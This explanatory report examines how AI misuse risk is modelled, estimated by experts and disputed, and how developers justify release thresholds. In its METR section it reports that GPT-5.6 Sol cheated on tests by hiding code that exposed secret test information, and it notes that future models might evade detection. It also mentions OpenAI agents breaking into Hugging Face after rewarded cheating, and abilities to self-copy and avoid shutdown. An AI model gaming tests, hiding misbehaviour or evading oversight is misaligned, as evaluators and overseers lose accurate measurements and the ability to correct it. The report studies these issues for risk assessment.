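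A computer then combined the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing a random value for each factor, multiplying the values, and repeating this many times. Each run used values from a single expert, which preserves disagreements that span several factors. Suppose one expert expects 100 successful attacks costing $10,000 each and another expects 1,000 costing $100,000 each. Their totals are $1 million and $100 million, which average about $50 million. Averaging their answers for each factor before multiplying would give only about $30 million.

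### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. It was higher still with a hypothetical system that could do every task in both benchmarks. The increase came mainly from more attackers or more attempts in some scenarios, and from a higher chance of success or more damage per attack in others.

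Human experts supplied the AI-related estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the others, Murray and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percentage points of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, those from the human experts implied a much larger increase in damage, in places more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low, unless the human experts were too pessimistic.

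The human estimates for ransomware were also very lopsided. Their average lay above the middle half of the simulated outcomes, so a small share of very costly outcomes accounted for much of the expected damage. With nine experts, it is hard to tell whether this reflects a real possibility of disaster or a few high upper limits from one or two experts.

The human experts' estimates rose more steeply with success on BountyBench than with success on Cybench. This may be because BountyBench's real vulnerabilities are better evidence about real attacks than Cybench's competition puzzles are. But Murray and colleagues note that the BountyBench tasks they selected may have covered a wider range of difficulty. Either way, the finding describes what experts believe a benchmark score implies. This part of the model used no attack data, so the finding cannot show that BountyBench predicts damage better.

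Experts disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark tasks became harder. They could draw on experience when judging how much current systems help criminals, but had to imagine what a much more capable system would do. Disagreement about probabilities did not grow in the same way, perhaps only because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Some answers suggested inattention or confusion. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, and another expert gave the same estimate for every level of ability.

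Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They hope that publishing the numbers will let experts identify which estimates they disagree about. That is a reasonable aim, but it gives a developer little help in deciding about the next release.

### Asking experts for the total

It would take less work to describe an AI system to experts and ask them directly how much damage it would cause in a year. The description could include far more information than two benchmark scores, and the experts could account for anything they considered important, including factors that nobody had put into a formula.

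The most important of these may be how people react. In the ransomware example near the start, AI doubled the chance that an attack succeeds, and expected damage rose from $1 million to $2 million a year. If the higher profits then attracted twice as many criminal groups, damage would rise to $4 million. If companies instead improved their defences until the chance of success fell to its old level, damage would return to $1 million. Attackers may also run out of easy targets, governments may intervene, and defenders can use the same AI systems to find and fix vulnerabilities. A product of fixed factors leaves out these reactions unless the experts allow for them in their answers, and each expert may do so differently.

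Step-by-step questions let experts answer only the parts they know about. An expert who knows how criminals move through a network may have no idea how many criminal groups there are. Narrow questions also make it more likely that everyone is judging the same thing. If asked for total damage, one expert may imagine attacks on small shops and another attacks on hospitals, so their answers differ even if they agree about both. A company also cannot tell from a single total which step of an attack is worth defending.

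Agreement on narrow questions can also be misleading, so ease of agreement is a poor reason to prefer them. If experts agree on every factor but would have given very different totals, they must disagree about something the questions left out, most likely the structure of the model. The researchers who chose that structure would then report a narrower range of totals than the experts would have given.

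Experiments on human judgement give some support to splitting questions into parts. The textbook *Uncertain Judgements* (O'Hagan and colleagues, 2006) cites work from 1988 to 1996 in which people made better probability judgements when they did this. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong found in 1994 that estimating the parts of a quantity and multiplying them helped mainly when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. Yearly damage from cybercrime fits that description. But researchers in such experiments know how the parts combine, which is one of the things in dispute in a model of AI misuse.

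Righetti's survey came close to comparing the two methods. The reviewers estimated each factor, saw the total the model implied, and then gave an overall judgement that could differ from it. Several changed the result, though Righetti found the model a good approximation overall. Because they had already seen the model's answer, their judgements are weak evidence of what they would have answered if asked directly. It would be fairer to ask half of the experts for the total first. For common crimes such as ransomware, researchers could then compare both sets of answers with the damage recorded a year later.

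### Checking a model against an event that has not happened

Such a check is not available for catastrophes. Even ten years without an epidemic of this kind would hardly distinguish Righetti's estimate with AI from his estimate without it.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, describes validation as one of the least developed parts of the field. Nobody can show that a risk model is accurate without outcomes to compare it with, and the models exist to help prevent those outcomes. The paper recommends partial checks instead. A randomised trial can test a single factor, as the trial of novices did for laboratory success. Modellers can also vary each input and see whether the conclusion changes. This shows which input errors would affect the conclusion, but a conclusion that stays the same can still be wrong.

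They also suggest listing each model's assumptions, with the evidence for each, and revising the model when an important assumption fails instead of on fixed dates. For example, both studies assume defences stay as they are. If companies that sell laboratory materials began checking customers much more strictly, Righetti's figures for practical obstacles would need revising at once.

Participants in the workshop thought many current estimates may be lower bounds, because modellers examine only a few of the ways AI could cause harm. Righetti's model, for example, leaves out organised groups and chemical weapons. But an estimate is a lower bound only if any overestimate of the harm it covers is no larger than the harm it leaves out. Suppose a risk model estimates $10 million of damage from the scenarios it includes, when the true figure is $4 million, and the scenarios it leaves out cause another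 $3 million. The true total is then $7 million, which is less than the estimate.

Another weak point is the usual assumption that factors are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider "rarely justified" because an AI system that is good at one part of an attack tends to be good at others. Suppose an expert thinks AI is equally likely to be very useful to attackers, making each of two steps 90% likely to succeed, or nearly useless, making each 10% likely. Each step then has a 50% chance of success, and multiplying these gives a 25% chance that both succeed. The correct figure is 41%, the average of 81% and 1%. SaferAI reduces this error by asking about each step at a stated level of AI ability and assuming that the previous step has succeeded. Its models leave out relations between the larger factors, such as profits and the number of attackers. Adding them could take many more estimates,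 since five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45, and each pair might need its own estimate.

Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's method with an earlier proposal, by some of the same researchers, for deciding when a cyber risk has become intolerable. Both use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows link each variable to those that depend on it, with a table of probabilities for every variable. SaferAI uses them to work through one attack at a time. The earlier proposal uses one to represent a whole system of attackers, AI abilities and defences, and calculates the probability that damage exceeds a set limit. Two risks with the same expected harm can differ in this probability. A certain loss of $10 million a year and a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion both average $10 million a year, but only the second could exceed a limit of $500 million.

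The arrows in these networks cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot show attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other. The probability tables also grow quickly. If every variable is either true or false, one that depends on three others needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024.

Participants in the workshop largely agreed that the field should keep several models for different questions and compare them. If models built on different assumptions give similar answers, their users can be more confident. Even if one model estimates damage at $2 million and another at $20 million, the same defence may prevent the most damage in both. This advice is sensible where the models really are different, but two models that use the same benchmark, or simulated experts drawn from the same language model, may give similar answers because they share an error.

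Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a more basic objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argued that a sound probability could come from the frequency of similar past events or be deduced from a reliable theory, and they found neither for human extinction caused by AI. That leaves personal judgement, which looks like a measurement when given as a number, even though nobody can check how good people are at judging events that occur once or never.

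Narayanan and Kapoor objected to estimates of extinction risk, and their objection applies to some of the models described here more than others. There are records of how often ransomware attacks have happened, but not of attacks with future AI systems. In Righetti's model, natural epidemics are a fair guide to deaths and a trial could measure laboratory success, but the figure for willingness to attack is close to the kind of judgement they distrust. Leaving out the number would not remove the judgement, because a developer who releases a system without safeguards on the grounds that such attackers are too rare to matter is also relying on an estimate of how rare they are.

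### The precedent of nuclear safety

Supporters of quantitative models for AI often point to nuclear power, where regulators had a similar dispute in the 1970s. They had relied on cautious engineering rules and strong containment buildings because they believed no credible accident would release much radiation. By 1966, experts had recognised that a melting reactor core could break through the containment. Regulators then had to argue that severe accidents were unlikely enough, which required some idea of their probability.

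In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), produced by a team led by MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale attempt to calculate the probability of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system from its component failures. The study traced what could follow from an initial fault. In an invented example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment then fails one time in ten, radiation would be released about once in a million years. WASH-1400 put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and its summary compared the danger to the public with that from meteorites.

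Critics attacked the study, and the Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis's group reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The group also called the summary misleading, but it judged the method sound and recommended using it more widely. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

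Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. American plants had by then run for a few hundred reactor-years in total, and the study's figure implied at most a few per cent chance of a meltdown over that period. One accident cannot refute such an estimate, but afterwards the study's ranking of causes looked much better than its estimate of the total risk. The Commission later made the method a regular part of regulation and adopted a benchmark of less than one severely damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years.

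A correct ranking of causes is useful only if somebody acts on it. The model's finding about small leaks had been public for more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, but it did not prevent the accident. In 1977 a valve had stuck open in a similar way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut the cooling, but the lesson did not reach Three Mile Island in time.

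The technical conditions were also better for reactors than they are for AI. Pumps and valves are numerous and fail often enough to count, so WASH-1400 could estimate the probability of a rare accident from the frequencies of common faults. Cyber models can do this to some extent, because parts of attacks fail and succeed every day, but criminals look for the weakest point in a system, unlike equipment that simply breaks. A reactor also stays much the same for decades, while the best AI systems change within months, so an estimate may be out of date before its review is finished. Jackson and colleagues add that engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI system.

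The most transferable use of a rough model is deciding what to study next. If the hypothetical trial in Righetti's model found a rise of 5 percentage points instead of 10, the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI would be about 0.8% instead of 1.1%. The chance would be about 11% if people were ten times as willing to attempt an attack as he assumes, and about 0.1% if they were a tenth as willing. Both are at the edges of his own range. For this threat, studying why people attempt such attacks, and whether access to AI affects their willingness, could therefore reduce the uncertainty far more than testing AI's abilities more precisely.

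## Studies of why the same results are read differently

Two readers of Righetti's model could accept the same trial result and still estimate the yearly chance of an epidemic differently, one at 0.1% and the other at 11%, because the trial does not show how many people would attempt an attack. People may therefore disagree about AI risk mainly because of their assumptions, and better data might change few minds. Researchers have tested parts of this claim by giving many analysts the same data and by questioning forecasters before and after new results.

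### One set of runs and three scores

Assumptions can matter as soon as someone marks a test. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol its standard set of more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to about a day. METR summarises such results as a 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need, so the time horizon is not, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, how long the model can keep running. In simplified form, METR fits a curve to the results:

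probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which the probability of success is one half.

To fit the curve, METR has to mark each run as a success or a failure, but Sol often cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. For example, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about a task's secret tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The time horizon depends on how METR treats the runs in which Sol cheated.

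| Runs in which Sol cheated | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the first value puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the last is equivalent to nearly seven working weeks. To see why the rule has such a large effect, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if those attempts are excluded and 80% if they count as successes, so its time horizon is below 16 hours under the first rule and above 16 hours under the other two.

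A company that wants finished software has good reason to count cheating as failure. Someone worried about hacking might be more impressed by the exploits than by honest solutions. The runs in which Sol cheated don't show how well it would have done had it kept to the rules. It might have solved none or all of those tasks, so the highest and lowest values are much like Manski's bounds. Leaving those runs out assumes that Sol would have done as well on them as on similar runs in which it did not cheat. More runs of the same kind would not resolve this uncertainty. New runs with different instructions might help, because METR thinks that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat.

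METR does not consider any of the three values robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend supported this. The choice of rule made little difference to that judgement, but it would matter a great deal to somebody who had only the time horizon.

### Many analysts with the same data

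METR published all three values, but readers of most studies see only the analysis that one team chose. Leamer used five imaginary readers to show how much such choices can matter, and later researchers recruited real analysts. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of footballers in the top English, French, German and Spanish leagues. They asked the teams whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams commented on each other's methods before completing their analyses.

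The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93. The median was 1.31, so the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with dark skin. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant difference. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the variation. Estimates also varied among the analyses that other teams rated highly.

Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the data in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (2021). They argued that the teams had interpreted the question differently. One team might ask whether players with dark skin receive more red cards, for whatever reason, while another asks whether referees treat the same behaviour differently. Only the second team needs to adjust for each player's position, because defenders foul more often. Once Auspurg and Brüderl fixed a precise question and used causal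 reasoning to choose the adjustments, the results varied only within a narrow range.

A larger experiment produced results that were harder to explain. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022), Breznau and colleagues asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams used the same international survey data and produced 1,253 statistical models.

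| | Supports the hypothesis | Does not support it | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 25% significantly negative | 58% not distinguishable from zero | 17% significantly positive |
| Teams' written conclusions | 26% | 61% | 13% say the data cannot test it |

Breznau and colleagues coded more than 100 decisions that the teams had made, such as which countries to include. Together with the researchers' characteristics, these decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates. The rest may still come from the decisions, because the effect of one decision may reverse when it is combined with another, and 1,253 models are too few to cover the possible combinations.

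Maya Mathur and colleagues also objected, in 2023, that almost all the estimated effects were small. They argued that the teams disagreed much more about statistical significance than about effect size, and that someone choosing a policy might treat nearly all the results alike. Auspurg and Brüderl (2024) argued that recent many-analyst studies had not properly identified why results varied, and that participants lacked the incentives of ordinary research. They thought these studies had therefore made social science look less credible than it is.

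George Borjas later worked with Breznau on the same experiment. In *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (2024), they found that teams who favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects, and teams who opposed it more negative ones, because they designed their models differently. The first analysis had missed this. With about 70 teams, the finding is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to sort disagreements neatly into facts and values. Researchers' values may affect which assumptions they find reasonable, and so which result they honestly report.

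### Opponents who understood each other

The teams in these experiments were estimating a relation in existing data, whereas people who disagree about an AI catastrophe are forecasting an event without precedent. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk of such a catastrophe. The project included an online forum and regular calls between opponents. The sceptical group had two specialists and nine superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned group had 11 researchers with knowledge of AI or AI safety.

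| Median answer | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

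An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The gap barely narrowed, and arguments made during the project explain only part of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited growing government and public attention to AI risk. Misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the remaining gap, because members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

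The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. They and the organisers produced about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The question that would most reduce disagreement between the two sides was whether METR or a similar group would find that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The forecasts of two participants, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael, show how the answer would reduce disagreement.

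| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that evaluators find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

Combining Blake's and Yael's views gives a 22% chance that evaluators find the abilities. Weighted by this chance, the average gap afterwards is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Using a logarithmic measure, Rosenberg and colleagues report that answering the question would close about 5% of the gap.

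This figure is small because it averages two larger effects that partly cancel. One finding would widen the gap by a third, and the opposite finding would narrow it by about 15%. The figure also depends on whose probability we use. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points, but with Yael's 31.5% it stays at 22.7. Yael could not expect the gap to shrink, because someone with consistent forecasts who expected new evidence to move them in a particular direction would already have changed their forecast. For the same reason, a sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% cannot give more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%.

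One question may also settle so little because the groups differ on several links at once. Rosenberg and colleagues name four: how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The groups' final medians differ by a factor of about 170. If the groups differed by a factor of 3.6 on each of four links, multiplying the links would produce that gap, and complete agreement on one link would still leave a factor of about 46.

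People who write down the links still have to choose which outcome to divide into steps. Several sceptics thought extinction unlikely because many things would have to go wrong, while concerned participants thought survival doubtful because many things would have to go right. If there are five independent steps with a 50% chance each, the outcome that needs all five has a probability of about 3%. The two groups cannot both be right about which outcome that is, and multiplying the probabilities does not show which group is right.

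Even people with similar estimates interpreted the same evidence in opposite ways. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, some concerned participants would be more worried because AI was advancing faster than they expected. Others would be less worried because the evaluators had caught the problem in time. METR reasoned the second way in 2026. Sol had cheated and hidden misbehaviour, but METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents. METR said it could become more concerned if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to evade detection.

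The project is weak evidence about disagreement in general. FRI chose participants because they disagreed, so the initial gap was partly due to recruitment, and people who were easily persuaded by the available evidence may have been too moderate to qualify. Participants also considered one question at a time, and several surprising events together might change their views more.

### A test condition that came true early

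In another project, published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters to say in advance what a test result would mean. They estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached various scores or abilities. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

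Most participants did not expect AI to pass the test until after 2030. Within months of the survey, FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already passed it. The low estimate of 0.3% had depended on that mistaken expectation. Someone whose estimate is 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test can give AI at most a 20% chance of passing, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. These medians may come from different people, so the calculation is only a rough guide. But this part of the error concerned a fact that anyone could have checked by giving the test to a newer model.

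If the experts had kept to their answers, their median would have risen fivefold. A later FRI survey, begun after o3's result, casts some doubt on whether specialists now see the risk that way. Its 77 forecasters and specialists again gave a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028. The two surveys had different participants and wording, so the figures do not prove that anyone ignored the result. People who imagine AI passing a hard test may also imagine other advances, but when a model does pass, they may notice what it still cannot do.

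The first survey also showed how much a conclusion depends on what happens after the test. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. With strong protection against misuse of the models and compulsory checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4%. Two people who agree about AI's abilities could therefore give risk estimates that differ threefold if only one expects governments and companies to adopt these measures.

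### How far a trial moved forecasters

The later survey gives the clearest evidence on whether data change opinions, because FRI questioned the same people before and after they learned the result of the laboratory trial of novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 65 of the 77 respondents answered again three months later. The result had surprised most of them, since they had expected about five times as many successes with AI as there were.

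| Change in the estimated risk of an outbreak | Participants |
|---|---|
| Lower | 26 |
| The same | 30 |
| Higher | 9 |

The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the trial. Estimates moved mostly in the expected direction, but the fall was small compared with the original disagreement. The middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Those who had predicted the trial's results most accurately began with a median of 0.18%, not much below the rest, so knowing how novices perform in a laboratory did not by itself lead to a very different view of the danger.

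Participants lowered their forecasts of whether novices could make a virus by much more than their forecasts of an outbreak. A causal model would suggest this, because the trial bears directly on whether novices can make a virus, while an outbreak also depends on motives, materials and defences. Participants' answers about future trials follow the same pattern. If a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate of outbreak risk would only about double, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

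The estimates were also much closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial result and to participants having seen each other's forecasts. The design cannot separate the two effects, and some people may simply have moved towards the group. Researchers could test this by showing the trial result to half of the participants and the other forecasts to the rest.

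### Values and the wording of questions

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement in public arguments about AI. Unlike forecasters answering the same survey, people in these arguments may not be trying to predict the same thing. The researchers used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman podcast episodes from 2018 to 2026, compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments, and identify the premises on which they conflicted. The table gives the share of root conflicts, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers resolved the others.

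| What the speakers disagree about | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 33.4% |

Most of the remaining conflicts concern definitions. In the debate about existential risk, 38.6% of the premises were factual, but only 19% of the conflicts were about facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether its abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

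These figures support the claim that assumptions matter more than current data, at least among guests of one podcast, but they are less precise than they look. Three-quarters of the conclusions relied on a premise that the speaker had not stated, so the language models had to supply it. Speakers left values unstated more often than any other kind of premise. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but classifying a conflict as one about causes or forecasts is often a matter of judgement. However, Koçak and colleagues expect research to narrow causal disagreements, and the laboratory trial is an example of how it can.

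Values played a larger part in the debate about AI companions, although the sample was too small to establish this firmly. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes them, argued that they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measured benefits but doubted that a relationship with an AI system could have the same worth as one with a person, and a better trial of loneliness would not settle that question.

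People can also support the same policy despite very different forecasts. One sceptic in FRI's 2023 project said governments should respond the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, because both are far too high. Closing the gap between the two groups' forecasts would not have changed what that participant thought governments should do.

Some apparent disagreements arise because people are answering different questions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die on which one side has a star and three other sides might have one. A person asked how confident to be that a star will come up could reasonably say 1/6, the share of sides known to have a star. A person asked whether a star could come up might say 4/6, the share that have or might have one. Both people have the same information, but their answers would look like a serious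 disagreement if somebody reported both as the probability of a star.

Conditional questions are especially easy to read in two ways. Suppose a survey asks how likely a catastrophe is if the government requires safety tests for AI. One forecaster may consider only the effect of the law and give a lower probability. Another may give a higher probability, reasoning that governments would pass such a law only if AI had become alarming. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their questions allowed both readings, and think most participants chose the second. Their results therefore do not show what participants thought a law would do. Participants may also have imagined different events when asked to assume that an AI system had resisted being shut down. A worried person might picture the system defying a government, while a sceptic might picture a harmless case that barely met the definition.

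### Finding the link in dispute

Written models let people who disagree about an overall estimate compare their assumptions one at a time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes a disagreement about biological risk that would suit this approach. Some sceptics can accept every high score on biology tests and still doubt that the scores imply much danger, because the tests arguably leave out physical obstacles.

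In the invented case below, two experts estimate how much extra damage an AI system would cause by helping criminals attack small companies. They agree that the system solved 80% of the tasks on a hacking test.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks solved | 80% | 80% |
| Criminal groups using the system | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 20 |
| Rise in the chance of success if defences stay the same | 5 points | 5 points |
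| Share of that rise left after companies improve their defences | 90% | 10% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Extra damage per year | $18 million | $2 million |

The table shows that the experts disagree only about defences. If they gave only their totals, an observer might think that one trusted the test and the other did not. A study of how quickly small companies fixed their systems after earlier attack tools appeared might settle the dispute, but another test would not, as with the two analysts of the laboratory procedure.

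The experts may not need to agree on an exact number, only on whether more than 25% of the rise remained. Above that level, a safeguard that cost $5 million a year and prevented all the extra damage would be worth its cost. If they agreed about every row and still disagreed about the safeguard, the reason would be something else, such as how much risk they were willing to accept.

Some people who think the danger is exaggerated also want the pathways to harm spelled out. In an essay for Breakthrough Journal, a magazine about technology and the environment, two writers reject much of the debate about human extinction but accept that AI brings real risks. They claim no special knowledge of AI, but they conclude from earlier arguments about nuclear power and climate change that people should examine "the actual pathways to catastrophic outcomes" and the assumptions behind precise-looking estimates.

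Their best example is a 2025 study of extinction risk by the American research organisation RAND. According to the essay, RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but considered it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough powerful greenhouse gases to cause it. The writers ask why an AI system that could take over industry on that scale could not make more warheads. Their objection is a good one, and they could make it because RAND had described both pathways instead of publishing only an overall probability.

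One step in their own argument needs the same examination. They point out that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after training had rewarded undetected cheating, and with the usual safeguards switched off. They infer that such incidents are weak evidence about commercial products. This follows only if the safeguards would have stopped the same behaviour, which developers could test by repeating the tasks in a secure simulation with the safeguards on.

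A written model may be less useful to people who distrust long chains of reasoning. Many sceptics in FRI's 2023 project gave little weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and a risk model is an argument of that kind. They said demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more. For them, the main use of a model would be to specify beforehand which demonstration would count as evidence.

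## How developers and regulators justify decisions from test results

Many developers already do part of what the sceptics in FRI's project wanted by stating in advance which demonstrated abilities will trigger a response. They do this in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. When developers release a model, they usually also publish a system card, which reports the tests and the thresholds the model has reached. These documents rarely contain a full causal model, but readers can often reconstruct the causal assumptions behind a decision.

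### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If it reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A model's capability therefore determines whether safeguards are required, but its release depends on how likely severe harm is with those safeguards in place, which OpenAI commits to assessing.

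Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic has changed its wording in what it calls a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but a model must now be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

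The two wordings could lead to different verdicts on the same test results. For example, a model that cuts the time a team of specialists needs from five years to two provides a large uplift, but the team still needs its specialists. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but did not cross CB-2.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and biological weapons

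Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and treated it as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic (2026) summarises the reasons on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its models. In the table, "tested" means Anthropic reports a measurement or a trial by experts, "argued" means it gives a reason, and "assumed" means the summary includes no measurement, trial or reason.

| Threshold | Step in the argument | Support |
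|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Opus 5.5 is broadly as capable in this field as certain earlier models | Tested |
| CB-1 | Those models could significantly help someone with a basic technical background | Assumed, as a precaution |
| CB-1 | Real-time filters and other safeguards are adequate for the resulting risk | Assumed |
| CB-2 | Opus 5.5 does about as well as Claude Mythos 5.1 on tests related to novel weapons | Tested |
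| CB-2 | It still has the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold | Tested, by expert judgement |
| CB-2 | A model with these weaknesses cannot replace scarce experts | Argued |
| CB-2 | The experts saw the best that the model can do | Assumed |
| CB-2 | A model that cannot replace scarce experts adds too little risk to need the stronger response | Assumed, in the definition of the threshold |

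Anthropic acknowledges the assumption behind CB-1, writing of Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes that threshold. The laboratory trial of novices left the same doubt about models from mid-2025.

For CB-2, the experts found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on abstracts, and made errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. These are good reasons to doubt that it could replace a specialist. But a team with a laboratory might find the errors by testing the model's suggestions. The argument therefore holds only if this testing would be too slow or too expensive, which depends on the team as well as the model.

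The safeguards step can fail in ways that no test of the model would reveal. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an eleven-month gap in which the filters were off for these chats. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report, where it also downgraded its verdict from February. A test of the filters shows how well they work when they are on, so it would not reveal such a gap. The contractors may be unlikely attackers, but that is a further assumption.

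Anthropic relies on its verdict on Opus 5.5 to judge two newer models. It reasons that Claude Sonnet 5.5, from September, doesn't reach CB-2 either, because it is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. It makes a similar argument for Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, for which it ran only automated tests in this field, without human experts or participants. This saves work, but if the verdict on Opus 5.5 is wrong, the other two lose much of their support. A model that is weaker on most tests may also be stronger at the one skill that matters. Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 at predicting properties of RNA sequences, although it had difficulty using its predictions to design new ones.

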